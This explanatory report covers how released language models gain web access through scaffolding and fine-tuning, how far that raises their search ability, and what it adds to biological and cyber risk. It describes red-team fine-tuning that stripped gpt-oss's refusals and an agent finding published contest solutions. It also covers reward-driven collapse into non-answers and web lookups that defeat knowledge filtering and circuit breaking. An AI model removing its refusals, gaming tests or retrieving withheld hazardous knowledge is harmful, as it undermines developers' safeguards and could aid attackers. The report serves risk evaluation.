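# Giving a released AI model internet access through fine-tuning, and how this changes its risks

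## What does it mean to give a released model internet access?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a web page, send an email or look up a fact. People connect it to the internet with ordinary software that turns some of the model's output into web requests and feeds the results back to it. They can also train the model further to use the connection well. Both steps can happen months or years after the developer tested and released the model, and both can change what the model can do and what harm it might cause.

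### How developers train and release a model

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts each next token well. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it receives, so it may answer a question with another question.

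Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and usually on human judgements about which of two responses is better, until it follows instructions in the way people prefer. At this stage, the model normally also learns to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a way to launder money. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) treat refusal as learned through instruction tuning in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. This behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge, so any later change to the weights can disrupt it.

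Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. It starts from the finished weights and adjusts them slightly, often using only a few thousand examples, and usually costs a small fraction of what pre-training did. Instruction tuning is one example, and so is an outsider training a downloaded model to search the internet.

Whether a stranger can fine-tune a released model to use the internet depends on how it was released. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers and users exchange text with the model. The company can log and filter requests, update the model or withdraw it, and if it sells fine-tuning, it runs the training itself. With an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. The developer cannot recall the weights, and whoever runs a copy decides which filters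 to keep.

### One run of a web agent

In 2021 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, then its main language model, to answer questions using a text-only browser. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, reproduces a run in which a user wants to know how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. Software gives the model a written summary containing the question, the state of the browser, and the number of actions left. The model writes a search command with the query "how to train crows to bring you gifts". The software sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and returns the results as numbered text. The model writes a command to open one of them, a birdwatching site's page on gifts from crows, and the software fetches it. The model then writes a quote command, and the software stores a passage from the page with its title and domain. The model then goes back to the results, with 96 of its 100 actions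 remaining.

From there it can open another result, scroll, or write the command that ends the browsing. Once it ends the browsing, the software gives it the question and the stored passages, and the model writes an answer from them. Text that isn't a valid command only uses up an action. The model has no record of earlier steps except the summary. Later web agents keep longer histories and use real browsers, but they follow the same loop of command, result and next command.

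WebGPT had read access. It could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in a form. Action access, which lets a model log in, post, send or buy, requires little more technically. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) explains how such a system works. The software shows the model either a screenshot or the page's accessibility tree, an outline that browsers keep for screen readers. Each button and text box in the outline has a reference number, so the model can reply with a command such as "type this text into element 39". In a browser where the user has already logged in, typing and clicking are enough to send an email or pay a bill.

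A model that only reads the web can still affect it. A search query sends text to somebody else's server, and OpenAI noted of WebGPT that even following links can have side effects (some sites put a confirmation or an unsubscribe request behind a plain link). Commercial products can also read less of the web than they appear to. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own web pages, asked AI services about them and logged every request. No service read content that a page displays only by running JavaScript. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered from a copy they had fetched earlier for a different user, so an answer could lag behind the page by half an hour to more than a day.

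### How common web use is

By late 2026, reading the web had become an ordinary feature of AI products. Chen and colleagues tested ten consumer apps on free accounts that autumn, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and all ten could search. Traffic figures also suggest that AI use of the web is common, but much automated traffic has nothing to do with agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites served by the network company is automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. However, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, also writing for Cloudflare, report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were gathering data for AI training. By Cloudflare's count, page fetches triggered by users' requests to an AI grew more than 15-fold during 2025, but from a low base, since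 all AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of page requests that year.

Action access is spreading too. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified about 177,000 publicly available tools for AI agents by whether they let a model perceive, reason or act. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein inferred use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tools. Software work accounts for 90% of the downloads, so many of these actions are edits to files. Still, the growth came mainly from general-purpose tools, which let a model operate a browser or a whole computer. Publicly available products of this kind include OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. *FP-Agent* (2026) covers these and two open-source equivalents, *Browser Use* and *Skyvern*.

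### Three routes to web access

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts search agents by whether their builders used prompting, supervised fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning to get them to search.

A builder can give a model internet access through **scaffolding** alone, without changing its weights. The builder writes instructions telling the model about a search tool and how to call it, and a program monitors the output for such calls. This would hardly have worked in 2021 because, as Nakano and colleagues pointed out, a model fresh from pre-training has not learned the format of valid commands. An instruction-tuned model can follow a format given in the prompt.

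Builders disagree about how well prompting alone works. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, call it often suboptimal because the model has never learned how best to use a search engine. Vardanyan, whose company sells a browser agent, argues from a year of running one that current models reason well enough, and that the design of the surrounding software decides whether the agent succeeds. They are discussing different models, however, as Jin and colleagues used open-weight models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial ones that production agents usually run on. Developers of the commercial models have also usually trained them to use tools, so a scaffold around one of them is "without training" only in the sense that the builder did none.

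WebGPT is the standard example of supervised fine-tuning on recorded browsing. OpenAI built a graphical version of the text browser and recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of contractors using it to answer questions. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the command that the human had issued at each step. This method, called imitation learning or behaviour cloning, teaches the model to operate the browser, but it does not directly optimise the quality of the answers and is unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copies.

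The team therefore added a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. Contractors compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its references, about 21,500 pairs in all. From roughly 16,000 of these the network learned to give any answer a single score $r$, scaled so that the difference between two scores yields the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

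$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. OpenAI used the scores for reinforcement learning, in which the model browses and answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It also used them for best-of-n sampling, in which the model answers the same question 4, 16 or 64 times and the software keeps the answer with the highest score. Best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning, and it changes no weights, requiring only extra computing time when the model is used. The strongest WebGPT combined imitation with best-of-64, and people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

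**Reinforcement learning with search in the loop.** Recorded browsing is expensive to collect. Jin and colleagues dispensed with it and let the model find out by trial and error when to search and for what. Their system, Search-R1, gives the model a question and a short instruction. Whenever the model writes a query between two agreed markers, the software stops it, retrieves three passages, pastes them into the text and lets the model carry on. The attempt ends when the model marks a final answer or runs out of turns. Training then maximises this quantity:

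$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$. $x$ is a question from the training set, and $y$ is the whole transcript of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its queries and the passages that the search engine returned. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many questions and attempts, so the first half of the formula is how often the model's final answer is right. The second half penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities that the model assigns to text have moved from those of the reference model,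 and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Jin and colleagues also exclude the retrieved passages from the calculation that updates the weights, so the model learns only from text it generated. Without this step, average accuracy on their seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

The reward does not depend on how the model searches, which has odd consequences. When Xu and colleagues retrained the system with a softer reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words, training could collapse and the model stopped answering. A missing answer scored zero, the same as a wrong one, so the model lost nothing by not answering. They fixed this by deducting 0.1 for an attempt without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer.

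A model can be trained to search using either stored data or the live internet. Search-R1 was trained to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. WebGPT had live web access in both training and use, and its developers judged the risk of this to be very low. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trains on a stored snapshot of the web and then switches to live search. According to *OffSeeker* (2026), most of the recent systems for longer research tasks train by reinforcement learning on the live web. Its own 8-billion-parameter agent learned entirely from stored data.

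### Which parts of the risk profile change

A model's risk profile has four parts: what the model can do, what it tends to do, what it can reach, and what safeguards surround it. One part can change without changing the others. On reach, Stein argues that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, but whether that tendency leads to harm depends on the agent's tools. For example, a model inclined to empty a bank account can't do so itself if it can only write text.

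| Part of the profile | Scaffold alone | Fine-tuning on recorded browsing | Reinforcement learning with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Same skill, but it can now look up what it lacks | Learns to browse as the demonstrators did | Can learn ways of searching that nobody demonstrated |
| What it is willing to do | Same weights, though it may behave differently in the new setting | May shift along with the weights | May shift along with the weights |
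| What it can reach | Whatever the tools allow | No change from the training itself | No change from the training itself |

The table omits safeguards because they depend less on the route than on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model can keep its filters in place whichever route a customer takes, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home has only the safeguards they choose to add. This affects how to interpret the evidence, because the research and the products largely use different models. Yang and colleagues found that 92% of 13 published methods for training models to use tools by reinforcement learning used the open-weight Qwen2.5 as a base model. By contrast, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that nearly all of 30 widely used agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

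The model's willingness to answer harmful requests is the hardest part to predict from the training method. The Search-R1 formula contains no reward for refusing. The drift penalty offers some protection, since a model that stays close to its reference version should keep most of its habits, including refusals. But training applies the penalty on factual quiz questions, so it only indirectly limits changes in how the model responds to harmful requests.

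To separate the effect of web access from the effect of training, an experimenter needs at least three versions of a model: the original without web access, the original with a search tool, and the trained model with the same tool. Jin and colleagues added a fourth, which they trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine. This version shows how much of the improvement comes from practice at answering questions alone.

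## How much more can the same model do once it is trained to use the web?

Training a model to use the web can make it much more capable, but the gain depends on the task and on what the developer had already taught the model. Software that fetches search results for the model can deliver much of the benefit if a question takes only one search to answer. On questions that take dozens of searches, however, one open-weight model from 2025 did no better with a browser than without one until researchers trained it to browse.

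### Measuring improvement in training compute

An early attempt at a general measure is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). They analysed 14 post-training enhancements, techniques that make a model more capable after its initial training, such as fine-tuning it to use a browser. Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

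1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model that took compute $C$ to train and lacks the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model that took the same compute $C$ and has the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first, so that the gain is $C'/C$.

If a model with a browser, trained with compute $C$, performs as well as a plain model trained with $C' = 5C$, the gain is 5. The method assumes that developers use compute as efficiently as they can, so that $C$ and $C'$ are the smallest amounts that reach that performance. Published results often give only a lower bound on the gain. When a small enhanced model beats a large plain one, $C'$ must be more than the large model's compute, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

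Davidson and colleagues compared WebGPT models trained on different numbers of human browsing demonstrations. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute rises in proportion to their parameters, which puts the gain from the extra demonstrations at about 13 times the training compute. Every model in the comparison had the browser, so this figure measures the benefit of extra practice to a model that could already browse, not the benefit of web access.

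Their other WebGPT figure, a gain of more than 220, does compare models with and without the web. It comes from TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The smallest WebGPT had 760 million parameters and kept the best of four answers. It beat the plain GPT-3 of the same size by more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did, and that larger model took about 220 times the compute.

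I would not put much weight on that number.

Nakano and colleagues pointed out that larger GPT-3 models did not give a higher share of answers that were both true and informative. When extra compute brings no improvement, $C'$ has no sensible value and almost any enhancement appears enormous. The comparison is also uneven because people graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were graded with an automated metric. And the figure combines the effects of the browser, the demonstrations and choosing among four answers.

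The cost estimate is more solid. OpenAI had 6,209 demonstrations, which Davidson and colleagues took to average 800 tokens each, and the models went through them two to five times. That makes 10 to 25 million tokens, against 300 billion in pre-training:

$$\frac{6{,}209 \times 800 \times (2 \text{ to } 5)}{300{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.003\% \text{ to } 0.008\%$$

Davidson and colleagues round this to 0.01%. The reward model that scored the answers needed about 35 million tokens, or another 0.01%. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. The estimate leaves out the contractors' labour and the extra computing time that best-of-64 sampling needs. Even so, far more people can afford to enhance a frontier model than to train one. This is one reason they recommend a safety buffer, a margin between the capability level that triggers safeguards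 and the level thought dangerous.

The gain also varies a lot between tasks. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call a search engine, a question-answering system, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the pre-training compute. Toolformer beat the largest GPT-3, which was trained with 20 times the compute, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. On another set of factual questions it beat a model trained with 7 times the compute. It showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translator. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain anywhere from 1 (no gain) to more than 20. Only part of this evidence concerns the web, and Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, which adds noise to the comparison.

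Davidson and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their method. They relied on published results instead of running experiments, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well. Most enhancements help in a narrow domain, whereas extra pre-training compute tends to help with most tasks, so a gain of 13 on one test does not make a model 13 times "bigger" in general. A gain at one model size may not hold at another. The ratio also can't be calculated when a plain model cannot do the task at all. For example, there is no $C'$ to estimate for booking a train ticket, because no amount of pre-training lets a disconnected model do it.

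### The same model with and without a browser

These estimates are for models from 2020 to 2023. Later research on search agents mostly reports plain test scores, but some studies test enough versions of the same model to separate the effect of web access from the effect of training.

Much of this work uses BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. In a test for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), human searchers solved 30% of these questions when they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

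*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's scores: 0.9% for GPT-4o, 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing and 51.5% for Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. Training to use the web probably doesn't account for the whole jump from 1.9% to 51.5%, because Deep Research is also a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-4o is not. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, scored 9.9% without web access, about five times GPT-4o's score with browsing.

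Lu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they kept the model fixed. They tested two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and the smaller GLM-Z1-9B, first without browsing and then with tools to search, click on results and open pages, before training both. They wrote hard practice questions by following chains of five to nine linked facts through a database and having another model blur the details, such as turning an exact date into a range. They discarded any question that GPT-4o with basic search could answer in four attempts. The models first imitated 858 successful browsing transcripts from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, then practised on 2,234 questions by reinforcement learning. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, with a small deduction for repeating similar queries. Lu and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, so nothing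 in the reward kept the model close to its earlier behaviour.

The table sets their results beside those of Jin and colleagues for Search-R1. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | No search | Search, no further training | Search and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, BrowseComp | 1.7 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| QwQ-32B, xbench-DeepSearch | 10.7 | 27.0 | 51.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BrowseComp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
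| GLM-Z1-9B, xbench-DeepSearch | 8.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven question sets | 18.1 | 20.6 to 30.4 | 38.5 |

Giving QwQ-32B a browser did not improve its score on BrowseComp. Imitation alone raised the score to 9.5%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 15.3%. Access alone probably didn't help because the untrained model hardly used the browser. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, it averaged 1.5 tool calls per question, compared with about 33 after imitation and about 36 after reinforcement learning. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search questions, a few calls were evidently more useful, as access alone more than doubled the model's score. The smaller model did worse on that test with a browser than without one.

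Training improves the model partly by giving it practice at a particular kind of puzzle. When Lu and colleagues replaced their practice questions with ones that annotators had written in the style of BrowseComp, QwQ-32B reached 22.2%. Training on easier questions from an older data set, HotpotQA, helped much less.

In Jin and colleagues' results, the "access only" score depends on how the model gets access. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 18.1% without search and only 20.6% when it had to decide for itself when to search and what for. When software ran a search on each question and pasted in the passages, the same model averaged 30.4%. Training with search raised the average to 38.5%, but a version trained without a search engine reached 27.1%, so practice at answering questions was enough for nearly half of the improvement over 18.1%. Lu and colleagues had no such version, so it is unclear how much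 of their gain on BrowseComp reflects better reasoning in general.

Training a model to search is of little use on the hardest questions if the model has no search tool. *DeepStress* (2026) removed the search tool from five agents that had learned to search, including Search-R1, and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They scored between 0% and 1%, because the skill they had learned depended on being able to look things up.

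### Models that arrive already trained

By 2026, a model could already have much of the skill needed to use the web when it was released. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B at 53.2% on BrowseComp before the paper's own training. QwQ-32B, with eight times the parameters, had scored 1.3% with a browser the year before. The test software differed, but a gap this large suggests that the developer had already trained the newer model extensively to use tools.

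Connecting such a model to the web therefore lets it use skills it already learned in training. In an early sign of this, Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 2.6% to 14.7% on BrowseComp when Lu and colleagues gave it the kind of browsing tools that had not helped QwQ-32B. More recent models gain more. In *AgentHop* (2026), whose questions require following citations from one scientific paper to another, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 48.6% without tools to 82.5% with them. Most of that gain came from opening papers and following their references, and keyword search added only about 3 points. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised models' accuracy at checking factual claims by 27 to 42 points.

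Even these models don't always use the web well. In the same study, open-weight models often answered from the short snippets on the search results page. On sports questions, 20% of those answers were out of date, compared with about 2% (one in 48) when the model cited a page it had opened.

High scores on BrowseComp also overstate how much models find by searching, because larger models can answer many of the questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* took away all the tools and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with search. When models had tools, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from something they had found. In another test, models could search,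 but the documents that supported the right answer were missing. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool, so fruitless searching led them away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

To get around this, *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Human searchers found them about as hard as BrowseComp. All 11 models scored below 2% without tools. With tools, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, with GPT-5.4 the highest. Almost none of the score can come from memory, so this is probably the clearest measure of how much web access helps a model that has already learned to search.

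Internet access adds less on questions that depend more on expertise. According to figures R&D World (2026) collected in June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 41.4% to 52.2%.

### What further training still adds

Outsiders can still improve a model that already browses well. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, to imitate search transcripts from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used no reinforcement learning. The models' scores rose by 5.3 to 18.9 points on BrowseComp and by 16.4 to 25.8 points on a Chinese version of the test.

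Those figures exclude context management, software that condenses or discards earlier steps so that a long search fits within the amount of text the model can take in. With context management, the trained 35-billion-parameter model reached 83.3%, almost matching the 84.4% of the model it had imitated. A cheap round of fine-tuning can thus bring a small model close to a much stronger one on this test, provided the stronger model's transcripts are available. Outsiders may therefore be able to add more to a released model as better models become available to imitate.

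The choice of practice questions also matters. Deng and colleagues trained the same model on several sets of 3,000 transcripts. The model scored 55.7% on BrowseComp after training on questions that took an average of 30 searches to solve, and 60.7% after training on questions that took 100. Deng and colleagues' own questions also took an average of 100 searches, but the team had removed shortcuts, such as a single clue that gives away the answer. Training on these questions raised the score to 63.9%.

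Some models benefit less. In *CAFE* (2026), imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to only 7.7%. The model is small and dates from 2024, so it may lack the reasoning ability that long searches require.

The best scores on BrowseComp, which GPT-4o almost completely failed in early 2025, are now around 90%, so the test has little room left to show improvement. R&D World reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents, and that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. Deng and colleagues list Kimi K3, an open-weight model, at 91.2%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% on a measure of "agentic search".

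### How much comes from access and how much from training

The improvement can't be split into fixed shares for web access and training, because the effect of each depends on the other. Training accounts for more of the improvement when the task requires a longer search. On the quiz questions that Jin and colleagues used, automatic search without any training produced about 60% of the total improvement. That share fell to about 12% when the model had to run its own searches. For QwQ-32B, access alone accounted for about 40% of the improvement on xbench-DeepSearch and none of it on BrowseComp.

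When a developer has already trained a model to use tools, web access appears to add more than further training does. Access adds at least 26 points on *LiveBrowseComp*'s recent facts, while further training by an outsider adds perhaps 5 to 19 points on BrowseComp. The developer's training still matters, but because it happened before release, its effect is counted as part of the gain from access.

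Nearly all of this evidence is about finding information. Models have also become good at taking actions, and Claude Mythos 5 completes 85% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. A model without access to a computer would score zero on this test, so comparing against a disconnected model, which works for search questions, does not measure how much of that ability came from training.

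## Does web access make a model more useful for biological or cyber attacks?

In the tests published so far, web access has made models somewhat more useful for tasks related to biological weapons but has added little to their hacking skill. Web access helps most when the model has to combine information from several publications. Removing a model's refusals can make a bigger difference than connecting it to the web.

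Developers test for these risks with stand-in tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, answering specialist virology questions or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer, because they can't let someone build a weapon. OpenAI sorts the results into levels under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has High capability in biology, the level below Critical, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

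### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

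The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero. The model kept its general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser, so gpt-oss practised alternating between reasoning and looking things up. The training data included public sets of biology questions, OpenAI's own specialist questions and the browsing tasks used to train Deep Research. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used its reasoning model o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

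The model's scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and the browsing tool. Refusals had the clearest effect on a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the trained version exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%. The trained version remained below the experts at finding protocol errors, despite the extra training.

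The trained model also scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on most tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or by doing lab work, but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, found that the two models scored about the same on average across four tests of its own. On those tests, gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a competing open-weight model, with browsing.

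OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser before release, so the study measures what further training adds to a model that can browse, not the effect of first connecting a model to the web. A model released without that skill, such as QwQ-32B, might gain more from the same training.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. The team did not fine-tune the competing models, so it probably underestimated what an adversary could do with them, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it is. But the training sets were small and the software around the model was simple, so gpt-oss may be capable of more than the tests showed. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The model has since spread widely, with the larger version downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according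 to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

The same approach achieved very little in cybersecurity. The main tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 of them with a command-line terminal, standard security tools and a browser, and blocked the sites where they found published solutions. On professional-level challenges the model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and still scored below o3. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

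The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped in only 4%. The model usually failed because it spent too long on slow commands, used its tools badly or dropped promising approaches too early, and rarely because it lacked information. Training it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and sampling several possible next steps to keep the best each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

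These results concern the web as a source of information. A model also needs a network connection to someone else's live system in order to attack it. A contest does not measure the value of that connection, because the target is part of the test environment.

### The same agent with browsing switched off

OpenAI has published more direct comparisons for its hosted products. The February 2025 *Deep research system card* gives results for OpenAI's research agent with and without browsing. The table shows the percentage of capture-the-flag challenges that the agent solved. The first two columns count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and the last two give the success rate of single attempts.

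| Level of challenge | No browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, one attempt | Browsing, one attempt, without looked-up hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82 | 92 | 62.9 | 59.1 |
| College | 55 | 91 | 56.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional | 47 | 70 | 29.6 | 17.7 |

Browsing greatly improved the agent's results, especially on college-level challenges, but OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from looking up answers. The challenges are public, and OpenAI found many attempts in which the agent had read a published solution or even found the hidden text itself. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the difference between browsing and not browsing fell within the margin of error.

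That correction makes sense for measuring skill, but it may understate how useful browsing is to a real attacker. Many real attacks exploit vulnerabilities that someone has already described publicly, and an attacker can find and follow those descriptions even though a contest would treat that as cheating.

In biology, most of the gains from browsing in this system card were small, although Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's past work had shown browsing to improve biology results substantially. Browsing raised scores by 1 percentage point on finding errors in laboratory protocols, 2 points on a similar published test, 3 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and 4 on tacit knowledge. The tacit-knowledge questions had never appeared online, so the agent could not have looked up the answers. OpenAI reports that browsing also helped on an unpublished set of virology questions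 because the agent found useful background information.

Averages over a whole test can hide large gains on a few kinds of question. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse and act on websites, and let SecureBio test a version trained not to refuse. SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks where combining sources helped little, and better where it helped a lot. Ten questions required a thorough literature search because each answer was in a single publication or a specific group of publications. The agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions of a different kind, the agent failed just as o3 had.

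Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. Still, the pattern fits the results on ordinary search tasks, where training to browse helped most with long searches. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High in biology because it reasoned that small improvements could add up to a model crossing the threshold. In hacking contests without browsing, the agent performed about as well as o3.

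### Looking up what the developer left out

Web access can also weaken the safeguard of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, because the model may be able to look up what it never learned. Developers apply this safeguard by removing documents on a hazardous subject from the pre-training data, so that the model can provide little information on that subject even if someone later removes its refusals.

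*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of hazardous knowledge and equally well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

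The protection failed when the models could read the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They tested each model on the questions with no help ("closed-book") and with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book"). The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

Another defence, called circuit breaking, worked better against this. It is extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of a hazardous subject, so it struggles to answer even when the answer is in the prompt. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book questions.

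Training a model to use the web combines fine-tuning with reading retrieved text. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to browse, so we can only guess whether ordinary training in web search would also disable circuit breaking, but the result with Wikipedia text makes it plausible.

However, the open-book test is easier than a real search. The model receives exactly the right abstract, and the team had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from it. The test shows that a filtered model can answer questions about the subject when it is given the relevant text. A real search may also require background knowledge that a filtered model lacks, because the model has to find scattered sources and combine them, which ChatGPT agent did better than o3.

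Two papers also examine the cost of restoring filtered knowledge through training. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could do this fairly efficiently to produce a full version for trusted users, but it would remain quite expensive for an adversary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures the cost for models trained on protein sequences, by filtering the training data for models of several sizes and then fine-tuning them to recover what they lost. An attacker using a language model avoids this cost whenever a web search can supply the missing fact.

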